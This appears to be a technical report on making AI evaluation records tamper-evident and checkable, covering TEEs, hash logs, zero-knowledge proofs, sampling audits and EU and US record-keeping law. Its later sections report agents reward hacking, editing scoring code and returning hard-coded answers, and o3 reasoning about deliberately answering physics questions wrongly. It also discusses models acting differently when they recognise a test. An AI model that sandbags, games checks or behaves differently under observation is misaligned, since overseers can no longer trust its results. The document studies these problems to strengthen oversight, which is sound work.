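Two pilots in 2026 used a proprietary model and confidential prompts. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the small, cheap member of its model family. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts to try to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

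*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents double-blind evaluation mainly as a defence against contamination, where a model scores well because it has already encountered the questions. Google had previously relied on contracts and promises not to log the prompts. Technical protection is a clear improvement for an evaluator that wants to reuse its questions.

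But Google also hosted the test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical account of the pilots, reports that it ran on an H100 enclave in Google's cloud. An evaluator worried about Google reading its prompts therefore had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail matter most when the host is the party the evaluator is worried about. The risk seems small for these prompts, because Google would have much to lose and little to gain from an attack. An unrelated host would be better for questions about building weapons or attacking computer networks, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

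NIST plans to work with OpenMined, using PySyft, on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's files. It expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

### Protecting the logs of current tools

Most evaluators could improve their records without waiting for special hardware. Inspect's log, for example, is an ordinary file that anyone with write access can edit.

An evaluator could add a short script that runs when Inspect finishes a task. The script would hash the log file, send the hash to an outside log, and upload the file to locked storage in an account that someone else controls. This would take seconds and catch later edits, but it would not protect the log file during the run or show which software wrote it.

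UK AISI reported in October 2026 that it had recently changed the security of its frontier evaluations and still had work to do. It has also released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Tools like this make transcript integrity more important, because a reviewer who checks a conclusion against a false transcript will wrongly confirm it.

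### What an outsider can check today

| System | What the hardware attests | Who keeps the log | Model | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The software image, the model, the test code and the dataset | A transparency log | 8 billion parameters, compressed | That a TEE loaded this model and test, and the score if the report covers it |
| Airlock | The recorder, the agent's starting software and the link between them | Microsoft's ledger | Any model the agent can reach over a network, but without attesting it | Which connections and file operations the recorder logged, once the system runs on real hardware |
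| 2024 pilot | The TEE's firmware, virtual machine and application | The participating organisations | GPT-2 | The participants' published account |
| 2026 pilots | The protected machine in Google's cloud | The announcements name no public log | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | The participants' published accounts |

Attestable Audits gives outsiders the most to check, but its prototype handled only a small model and simple questions. The 2026 pilots used a commercial model and secret prompts, but neither OpenMined nor Isaac and colleagues point readers to a verifiable attestation report. For frontier evaluations, no one appears to have published attested records that the public can check.

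Secrecy does not fully explain this. The participants could publish the attestation report, the hash of the code they approved, salted hashes of the prompts and weights, and a score signed inside the TEE without revealing the files themselves. They designed the pilots to protect each side from the other, and each side could examine the attestation for itself, but outside readers have to rely on the participants' account.

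## What can an unaltered record still get wrong?

A record can pass all eight of the outsider's checks and still lead to a false conclusion, because the checks don't show what else the evaluator ran or whether the score means what the evaluator claims.

### Runs that nobody declared

The best-documented case of publishing only the best of many results concerns Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena), a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

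Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that the site showed its models to users too rarely. In reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. According to The Decoder, the operators also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version users prefer.

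LMArena adds that two submissions of the same model, rated 1069 and 1054, were within each other's margins of error. That is a fair point about the two ratings, but the same random error inflates the rating of a version chosen because it scored highest. If each rating has a 95% margin of 20 points either way, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about 20 points above its true rating by chance.

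The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, should remove much of this luck. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the site marks its rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins. But developers can still test several unreleased versions, withdraw any of them, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every such score and limit how many private versions a company could test at once, for example to three.

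Publishing the hash of a run manifest before testing would stop an evaluator from dropping a bad result afterwards. It would also limit what the evaluator could gain from rehearsals. In the 500-task test with a success rate of 41%, repeated runs would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 percentage points, so an evaluator that ran the test 27 times and published the best result could reach about 45%. If it had to commit to a manifest after rehearsing, the official score would not benefit from earlier luck, but it could still benefit from what the evaluator had learned, such as which prompt wording suits these particular tasks.

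An evaluator could also log several manifests and reveal only the one that led to good results, because outsiders see only the hash of each manifest until the evaluator reveals the manifest itself. To guard against this, a log could require each evaluator to number its manifests and sign them with one registered key, so that outsiders can ask about the missing ones. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* includes a ledger of attempts in each audit record and allows a formal certificate only after an independent party has verified and countersigned the result.

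Using an unpredictable public number to select tasks from a large pool once the manifest is in the log can make rehearsals less useful. However, none of these measures reveals rehearsals on machines that outsiders don't know about. The developer's request logs would show the extra runs if a third party tested a model through the developer's interface, but no other party would have a record of them if the developer tested its own model.

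Even when every run is in the archive, the rule for counting them can change the result. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work. In one of the team's earlier experiments, a panel showed the agent a clinic's new location before it confirmed a booking, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The plan excluded runs in which the model did not open the screenshot of that panel, but the software never enforced this. Applying the rule gives 6 of 7, and a literal reading, which also excludes a run that never reached the panel, gives 6 of 6. The researchers publish all three figures, which range from 60% to 100%.

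### Which model answered?

When an evaluator tests a model over a network, the record usually contains the model's name but little evidence that the name is right. For example, the manifest that Kadu and colleagues use fixes the model identifier they requested. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard matched the public one. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place there, apparently in a version tuned for conversation that differed from the public release.

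When a developer lists a model on Arena shortly before releasing it, Arena now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The policy includes no method for detecting differences.

Running the model inside a TEE gives much stronger evidence because the TEE can hash the weights, as in Attestable Audits. But the outsider still has to connect the hash to a model, and archives often leave out the weights because they are large. *Answer Delivery Under a Shared Token Budget* (2026), a study of how models finish their answers within a length limit, seals its files with hashes. Its offline check does not rehash the model files, which are several gigabytes and missing from the archive. A reader can therefore confirm which hash the researchers recorded, but not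 that it belongs to the model they name.

Over a remote interface, an outsider can only compare behaviour. One method is to question both the remote service and a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the answers differ by more than chance. Scores alone are a weak basis for this. If both models score near 50%, each score comes from its own random sample of questions, and the outsider accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chances of noticing a swap are as follows:

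| True difference between the models | Chance of noticing with 500 questions each | Chance of noticing with 5,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 16% | 85% |
| 5 percentage points | 35% | over 99% |
| 10 percentage points | 89% | over 99% |

Comparing the wording of the answers uses more of the evidence and should need fewer questions, but it can't catch every swap. A developer could recognise the checker's questions and send only those to the genuine model. Su and colleagues showed that the comparison would also miss a change that leaves the test answers the same.

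If the developer won't run the whole test in a TEE, it could publish a salted hash of its weights beforehand and keep the weights. In a dispute, it would load them into a TEE, which would check that they match the hash and rerun a random sample of the saved prompts. The new answers would rarely match the old ones word for word, but they would probably expose a developer that had substituted a much stronger or weaker model.

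### Failures that never happened

An attested recorder can faithfully record a test that didn't work. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested coding agents on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. During one evaluation of 100 tasks, a spending limit and an expired credential each cut the agent off from its model. The test software still used up the permitted rounds without calling the model, then graded the blank template it had supplied. The log listed these tasks as failures caused by an unproved statement.

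Lwin found 16 such records by looking for runs that had used no tokens, and reran those tasks. All five tasks in one batch then succeeded, a difference of five percentage points on a 100-task test. Authentication errors produced another 229 false failure records in the study, and five valid proofs failed because the scorer lacked software it needed.

Signatures and locks would have preserved these errors along with the token counts that revealed them, which is a good reason to include such details in a record. A simple fix is for the software to stop when a turn uses no tokens and report an interruption instead of a failure. The manifest's rule for interrupted tests should define what counts as an interruption.

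A hash can also be taken from the wrong file. In 5 of 97 cases, the proof on disk differed from the one the agent had submitted, because the software had reused its folders. If a recorder had hashed the files on disk, outsiders could have confirmed that these five files were unaltered, even though they were the wrong proofs. Lwin's framework avoids this by tying the submission, the compiler's result and a reviewer's approval to a single hash.

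The study also shows how retries can affect a comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol at a high effort setting, the agent solved 97 tasks without the framework. The framework also solved 97 at first, then reached 100 by retrying the remaining three. Lwin discloses the retries, and they may have been fair, since the agent on its own had up to eight samples per task. Still, the three-task difference is weak evidence that the framework helped.

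### Reading the logs

Somebody has to read the record to find errors like these. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they found with reports from evaluation organisations. They group the problems by the inference that each one undermines:

| Inference | What goes wrong | Examples |
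|---|---|---|
| From the score to the agent's ability | The score is too high | Agents find the answers online, return hard-coded solutions, or edit the scoring code |
| From the score to the agent's ability | The score is too low | Tools are missing, refusals count as failures, or a scoring bug understates a result (by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark) |
| From ability to usefulness | The result doesn't carry over to real work | Maintainers would not accept half of the passing solutions on a coding benchmark |
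| From ability to safe use | The score hides harmful conduct | A customer service agent refunds more than double the correct amount |

Researchers analyzed logs from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty: nine conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers also measured how often an agent would complete a task five times out of five. Across 13 agents, this rate averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones.

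The average roughly doubled because agents almost never passed the excluded half of the tasks. The two averages imply a success rate of just 1.6% on those tasks. The researchers had also begun their search with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The finding therefore depends on whether the excluded tasks were faulty. They probably were, since the researchers checked each one by hand and another team had already found many of the same problems.

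Other audits have found many faults that raise scores. Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of reward hacking in 67.0% of the runs on one science benchmark. On another benchmark, an agent that was supposed to discover an efficient sorting procedure submitted a published one, with no sign in the log that it had searched for its own, and received the full score of 1.0. Where the researchers could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00.

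Agent logs can run to millions of tokens, so language models do much of the log analysis, and they can make mistakes just as other automated graders do. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also want evaluators to compare the model's labels with those of human readers, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the model's instructions.

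### Scoring the saved files again

An outsider who doubts the scorer can rescore the saved files with different code. Kadu and colleagues did this for 76 episodes produced by simple scripts, not AI models. Their second scorer shared no code with the first and never contradicted it, but could not resolve 46 checks in 15 of the episodes.

The audit record gives the second scorer's file path but no hash, so it doesn't establish which version produced this result. The version matters because the researchers later added a rule about whether the agent had booked the nearest free appointment. The earlier version, which didn't apply this rule, had determined whether the booking was right in all 76 episodes. When the researchers ran the new version on the same episodes, it could not determine this in 41 of them.

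Missing data in the archive can also limit re-scoring. In five earlier experiments with AI models, the saved files never included the full set of appointments available at booking. The second scorer could confirm all 32 failures, because a single broken requirement establishes a failure, but it could not fully confirm any of the 46 successes. Only new runs could supply the missing data. The archives from the later insurance experiments held enough to confirm every verdict. Evaluators should list everything the scorer's verdict depends on before they decide what the recorder will save.

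Two other projects keep better track of versions. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that combine several language models, includes the scorer's identity in the definition of each comparison. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models fix software problems and prove that their fixes work, changed its checking code many times over five weeks. Its records show which verdicts came from an outdated check, and *SWE-Proof* re-derived 102 of these verdicts after tightening one check.

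Re-scoring also works only if the saved files are sound. Kadu and colleagues asked another AI agent to design corrupted archives and ran their own checks on them. The checks caught 25 of 39 but accepted 12 as clean, while a simple log check caught 4. They also rejected 3 of 16 archives that the agent had labelled valid. These figures are rough, because the researchers dispute 19 of the agent's labels. An anchored hash would expose later edits without any of these checks, but it would not expose data that were faulty when saved.

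### A model that behaves differently under test

A record can be accurate, complete and correctly scored, and still mislead outsiders about how a model behaves elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer incorrectly. The record of such a test would accurately show the incorrect answers, but an outsider would be wrong to conclude that the model was bad at physics. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so having considered it did not change its score.

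In both cases, the model's written reasoning revealed the problem. An evaluator testing over a remote interface may never receive this reasoning, and a model might underperform without writing down a plan.

If an agent completes a dangerous task without a shortcut, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the test, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Good behaviour in a safety test is also weak evidence about ordinary use if the model could tell that it was being tested.

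Attested sandboxes might make tests easier to recognise. For example, a capable agent could learn to notice Airlock's fake credentials and delayed connections. Developers could reduce this problem by using the same sandbox and recorder for ordinary work, which would also give them records of normal behaviour to compare with the test.

### Does proof give weak tests undeserved authority?

Readers may trust a score more because it carries a chip maker's signature, even though the signature doesn't improve the test. Lwin similarly warns that a mathematical proof that software meets an inadequate specification can create "unwarranted confidence in unsafe systems". Developers also have a commercial reason to encourage the confusion, since "cryptographically verified" sounds impressive to customers who don't know what the verification covered.

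The cases in this section only partly support one reply that defenders of these mechanisms can make, that nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a record nobody trusts. If a critic points to 16 failures with no model calls, an evaluator with editable logs can claim that the critic's copy is corrupt or out of date. But Lwin, Kirgis and colleagues, and Kadu and colleagues all found their errors without attested hardware. They needed detailed logs, and they had little reason to suspect the people who kept them.

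The reply is more persuasive when the two sides disagree about the facts. In the Chatbot Arena dispute, Singh and colleagues used data that included about 5,800 comparisons scraped from the site, and the operators rejected their conclusions. A public log of every test each company started would have settled how many versions each company had tried.

The danger that protected records will gain undeserved authority seems to be a reason to present results more carefully, not to leave records unprotected. Kadu and colleagues offer a good model with a table that lists each check alongside what passing it does not prove. Cost is a more serious concern. An evaluator with a small budget should probably pay people to read its logs before it pays for attested hardware, and anchor the log hashes in the meantime, which costs very little.

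## How can outsiders check records they may not read?

Reading an evaluation's logs is often the best way to find errors in it, but evaluators can have good reasons to withhold the logs from outsiders. A transcript from a test of biological or hacking skills may contain a working answer. If an evaluator publishes private test questions, developers can train on them and spoil the test. Developers may regard hidden prompts or a model's reasoning as trade secrets, and transcripts based on real conversations contain personal data.

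An evaluator can also use these reasons as an excuse, for instance by calling an embarrassing transcript hazardous. Outsiders therefore need ways to check a record without reading all of it.

### Verifying without reading

*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), an individual internet draft, proposes a log format for auditors who may check that a log is intact but may not read its contents. Each record has a short header and a body. The header includes the hash of the previous header and the hash of the body, so the headers form a hash chain of their own. The evaluator can encrypt the bodies and give the auditor only the headers. The auditor can then check the chain without a key by computing one hash per record.

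The headers still reveal each record's type, the size of its body, and usually the time. In a test with hazardous questions, a rival might guess from the sizes which questions the model answered, because refusals tend to be short. An evaluator could prevent this by padding all the bodies to the same length.

### Committing to a yes or no

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can explain how to make a certain toxin. The evaluator wants to commit to a yes-or-no result now and reveal it later. Publishing a plain hash of the result would give it away.

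The earlier toy hash (start with 7, multiply by 31, add the new number, keep the last two digits) shows why. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, "yes" gives 18 and "no" gives 17, so anyone who sees 18 knows the answer was yes. SHA-256 has the same problem, because a reader only has to hash the two possible inputs and compare.

A salt, the random number that also protects short secrets in a run manifest, keeps readers from working out the result from the hash. Suppose the evaluator hashes a salt of 52 before the result. The salt changes the toy hash from 7 to 69, and "yes" then changes it to 40. A reader who sees 40 can't tell what the result was, because a salt of 23 followed by "no" also gives 40. To open the entry later, the evaluator reveals the salt and the result, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

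With the toy hash, the evaluator could cheat by claiming that the salt was 23 and the result was "no". With SHA-256 and a 32-byte salt, nobody knows a feasible way to find another salt and result that produce the same hash, and there are far too many salts for a reader to try them all.

Every entry needs its own salt. If the evaluator used one salt throughout, opening a single entry would reveal it, and readers could then test both possible answers against every other entry. The evaluator also has to keep the salts, since it can't open an entry without its salt. An evaluator that regretted a result could claim to have lost the salt, so it should deposit a copy of every salt with someone else at the start.

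### Withholding a passage

An evaluator can apply the same method to a whole transcript by salting each event and making it a leaf of a Merkle tree. Suppose the record of task 137 has 212 events, and event 90 contains dangerous instructions. The evaluator publishes the other 211 events with their salts, but only the hash of event 90. An outsider can still recompute the root. If it matches the root in the log, the outsider knows that the 211 events are unchanged, that exactly one event is missing, and where it belongs.

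The evaluator can also show only event 90 to an inspector with security clearance, along with at most eight hashes that connect it to the root. The inspector can confirm that this is the withheld event without seeing any of the others.

Outsiders still depend on someone to judge whether the evaluator withheld only what it should have. If the agent edited the scoring code in event 90 and the evaluator withheld that event, the published transcript may show no sign of the edit. An inspector who reads the withheld event could state publicly whether the reason for withholding it was genuine.

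To hide one sentence, the evaluator has to withhold the whole event, unless the recorder split long messages into smaller pieces before hashing them. Somebody also has to check that later events don't repeat the withheld text, as they might if the agent quotes its own notes.

### Sending the question to the record

An outsider can check a record without reading it by sending a program to read it. Both sides approve and sign the program, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs it on the private files and releases only the agreed output, as in the 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic. When the program includes a language model that reads the transcripts, advocates call the arrangement an "auditor in a box".

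A regulator might ask how many of the 500 transcripts show the agent contacting a forbidden website. The program should first hash every transcript and compare the hashes with those in the outside log. Otherwise, the evaluator could supply 500 cleaned-up copies. The program then counts the matching transcripts and releases only the total.

If each run of the program releases only a yes or a no, it reveals at most one bit of information. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among about a million, so the two sides also need to agree on how many questions the outsider may ask.

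A simple program that searches for web addresses is easier to trust than a language model, but it can't determine whether an agent was trying to deceive someone. A language model might be able to, but the transcript could contain text designed to mislead it. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can test such text on its own copy until it works. Choosing at random among several models at the last moment makes this harder.

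The model will also make mistakes, and the outsider can't read the transcript to check its answers. The two sides so need an appeals procedure, such as asking a second, narrower question to settle whether the first answer was wrong. As with other TEEs, an unrelated company should host the machine.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret data that went into it. The checker relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to evaluation results in four steps:

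1. The developer converts its model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the usual way.
3. For each answer, it makes a proof that a model whose weights have the published hash gives this answer to this question.
4. It publishes all the proofs together, or makes one further proof that they are valid and add up to the stated score.

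Outsiders who get only the single proof in the last step learn just the score. If they get all the proofs, they also see the answers and can look for problems the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition model working less well for some groups.

A developer could also hide the questions, but South and colleagues point out that a score on unknown questions means nothing by itself. A published hash of the question set would at least let readers compare two models on the same hidden test.

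In 2024, generating these proofs took too long to be practical for any useful language model. South and colleagues tested a model with only 250,000 parameters, and a single proof took 46 minutes. Each generated token needs its own proof, so at that rate a transcript of 50,000 tokens would have taken over four years of machine time, although many machines could share the work.

Proofs now need much less computation than they did then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes it as a prototype for models that use only part of their network for each token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that can prove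 inference on longer texts but does not keep the weights secret.

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | 2.7 seconds | yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | 2.4 seconds | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | no |
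| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | about 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds | yes |

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software processing the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference software. Proving a short test is affordable. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

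Length is a bigger obstacle for agents. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't cover random sampling or hide the model's architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, so 500 tasks of that length would take about 55 hours on one GPU. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

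FlashProve and Sable also prove the behaviour of a substitute for the model, an integer version that calculates with whole numbers so that each step has exactly one correct result. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can change with the hardware and the number of requests in a batch. The two versions often choose different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token.

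An evaluator that wants to prove its test afterwards therefore has to run it on the integer version, which may score differently from the original. On two models from the Qwen3 family, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. That is close enough for many purposes, but not for ranking two models whose scores differ by one point.

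In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the stand-in by accepting ordinary arithmetic within a rounding tolerance and proving only a random sample of the steps. By default, however, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass the check. Song, an independent researcher, tested one complete proof system on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and each proof took 450 seconds.

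A proof of this kind gives outsiders much stronger evidence of which model answered than a comparison of answers does. It provides less evidence about the rest of an agent test, because it shows how the model responded to a tool result but not whether the evaluator invented that result. South and colleagues also consider it much harder to prove that a model's code passes its tests while keeping the code secret. An agent evaluation would therefore still need an attested recorder and scorer.

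### How many records must an inspector read?

An inspector who may read some records in confidence can learn a lot from a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, each random draw has a 1 − f chance of missing them, so the chance that k draws all miss is about (1 − f)^k. When 5% of the records are false, the chance that 59 draws all miss is about 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one false record.

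The size of the archive hardly matters. In the 500-task test, 5% would be 25 false records. The exact chance of missing them all is slightly lower, at 4.0%, because the inspector doesn't draw any record twice. With 500,000 records, 59 draws would still be enough. But the required number rises quickly as falsification becomes rarer:

| Share of records that are false | Draws for a 95% chance of including one |
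|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| One record in an archive of 500 | 475 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching an inflated score but likely to miss a single hidden incident. If one dangerous success among 500 runs would change a regulator's decision, someone has to read nearly all 500.

An inspector can get by with fewer draws by considering the evaluator's motive. An evaluator who wants a higher score could raise it from 41% to 46% by reporting 25 failures as passes. The false records would then make up nearly 11% of the 230 reported passes, so about 27 draws from the passes would be enough. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the evaluator may prefer to hide successes, and the inspector should sample the reported failures instead.

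These figures assume that the evaluator could no longer edit the records by the time of the draw. If it can still edit them when it learns which 59 the inspector wants, it only has to clean up those 59. Hashes in an outside log prevent this.

The evaluator must not control which records are sampled. It could do so even if the sample were derived from a hash of its own records, a method that looks impartial and needs no outside help. Before publishing anything, it could change a salt, compute the new hash and check the resulting sample, repeating this until the sample contained no false records. With 59 draws and 5% of the records false, about one attempt in 20 would succeed, and each attempt takes a fraction of a second.

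Song's protocol accounts for a cheat who tries up to 2^64 times. Keeping the chance of escape at 5% against that many attempts would take 924 draws instead of 59. Using a random number that somebody else publishes after the hashes are in the log takes much less work.

The evaluator also has to produce every record in the sample. If it can report a record as lost without penalty, it will report the false ones as lost, so the inspector should count a missing record as false.

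The hardest condition to meet is that the inspector recognises a false record on reading it. Hashes expose later edits, so the inspector has to find records that were false when the evaluator logged them, and a careful forgery may read like any other transcript. An inspector who spots only half of the false records in the sample needs to draw 119 records instead of 59. Comparing the sample with a separate source, such as the developer's own request logs, should make false records easier to spot.

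South and colleagues suggest a similar approach for models already in use. Users would challenge a random selection of answers, and the provider would have to prove that the evaluated model could have produced them. Each proof covers only the challenged answer, but proving a selection takes far less computation than proving every answer.

### Erasing data that nobody can delete

Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require an organisation to erase someone's personal data. An evaluator that has locked a transcript for five years can't delete it during that time, even if the law requires it.

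The usual answer is to encrypt the data before locking it and destroy the key when the data must be erased. Sparysh and Verteletskyi designed their format to support this. The hash in each header covers the encrypted body, so the chain still verifies after the key is destroyed. The system also logs which key it destroyed, and later checkers report that the record exists but is unreadable.

If one key protects a whole evaluation, deleting it to erase one person's name makes all 500 transcripts unreadable. Giving each transcript its own key would be better, and encrypting names and contact details separately would be better still, because the rest of the transcript would stay readable.

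The legal standing of this method is disputed. Defenders can argue that data nobody can read are effectively deleted. Critics can reply that the encrypted data still exist, that a copy of the key may survive, and that someone may break the encryption decades later. Sparysh and Verteletskyi do not claim that their format satisfies any legal duty. An evaluator can't undo a lock, so it should settle the legal question before locking any personal data.

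The evaluator also has to consider what it put in public logs. An unsalted hash of a phone number would still identify the person, because there are few enough phone numbers to try them all. If the hash is salted, the evaluator can destroy the salt along with the key.

An evaluator that can erase records can also destroy evidence. It could find a person's name in an embarrassing transcript, destroy the encryption key for the whole file and cite privacy. Outsiders would see the log entry for the destroyed key but could not tell what the transcript contained. The entry also doesn't prove that the evaluator kept no copy, so the person who asked for erasure has to trust the evaluator too.

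One safeguard is to split the key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it, and give one each to the evaluator, an auditor and a third organisation. The evaluator then can't make the record unreadable on its own. Before agreeing to destroy a second part, the auditor can read the transcript and keep a signed copy with the personal details removed.

Keeping personal data out of the record is simpler. Many tests can use invented people, as τ-Bench Airline does with its simulated customers. Evaluators that test models on real users' conversations don't have that option and should probably choose shorter retention periods for those files.

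## Which laws, standards and auditors call for such records?

Before an evaluator shortens its retention periods to protect personal data, it has to find out whether any law requires it to keep the records. Several AI laws require companies to keep records of some kind, but few require them to make those records checkable by giving outsiders a way to detect changes. A company can satisfy a duty to keep logs with an editable file on its own server. The US storage rule for broker-dealers requires them both to keep records and to make them checkable.

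### The EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no minimum contents for other high-risk systems, and it does not require any of these logs to be protected from alteration.

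Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep its logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19 sets the same minimum for the company that provides the system. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a company with ordinary logs will struggle if a regulator asks it, six months later, to prove that nobody modified them.

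Those logs describe a system in use. Test records belong to the technical documentation, which under Annex IV of the EU AI Act includes test logs and dated, signed test reports. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation "at the disposal of the national competent authorities" for ten years after the system goes on the market. The ten-year period is useful, but a manager's signature on a report does not protect the test logs behind it. These duties fall on providers and deployers, so an institute that tests another organisation's system would not normally have them.

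The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

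The omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office has five years to act against an infringement by a company it supervises directly, but a deployer that keeps its logs for the six-month minimum may have lawfully deleted them four and a half years before that period ends.

Another of the omnibus's powers may matter more for AI evaluations. Companies face fines if they give the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If the AI Office asked a developer for every run of a test, the developer would risk a fine by leaving out its failed rehearsals. How well this threat deters omissions depends on how likely the AI Office is to detect them, but it addresses completeness, where the technical mechanisms are weakest.

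### The EU code and the American states

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and companies can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to keep each model's documentation up to date and to give it to the AI Office on request, as ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets out. They must also keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. An outsider would want those versions to check whether a company had quietly corrected its documentation.

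The code goes further than the Act's logging articles in one respect. According to the law firm Freshfields, Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation's integrity, retain it as evidence and protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase covers mistaken edits and corrupted disks, which backups and access controls would guard against, but not a company deliberately rewriting its own documentation. The documentation covered by the measure is a description of the model, which is much less than an evaluation transcript. A different measure, in the code's chapter on safety and security, covers additional documentation for the models with the greatest risks.

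California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been the main template for state laws in the United States, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach, in which developers of the most advanced models design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. A government body can verify a claim about a test only if the evidence still exists in its original form. A state could improve its chances of verifying such claims by asking developers to deposit a hash of their test records whenever they publish a safety report. This would take developers minutes and reveal no trade secrets.

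New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally imposed a stronger record-keeping duty. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to document and retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The state then repealed that version and replaced it with a new article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The amendments align the law with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

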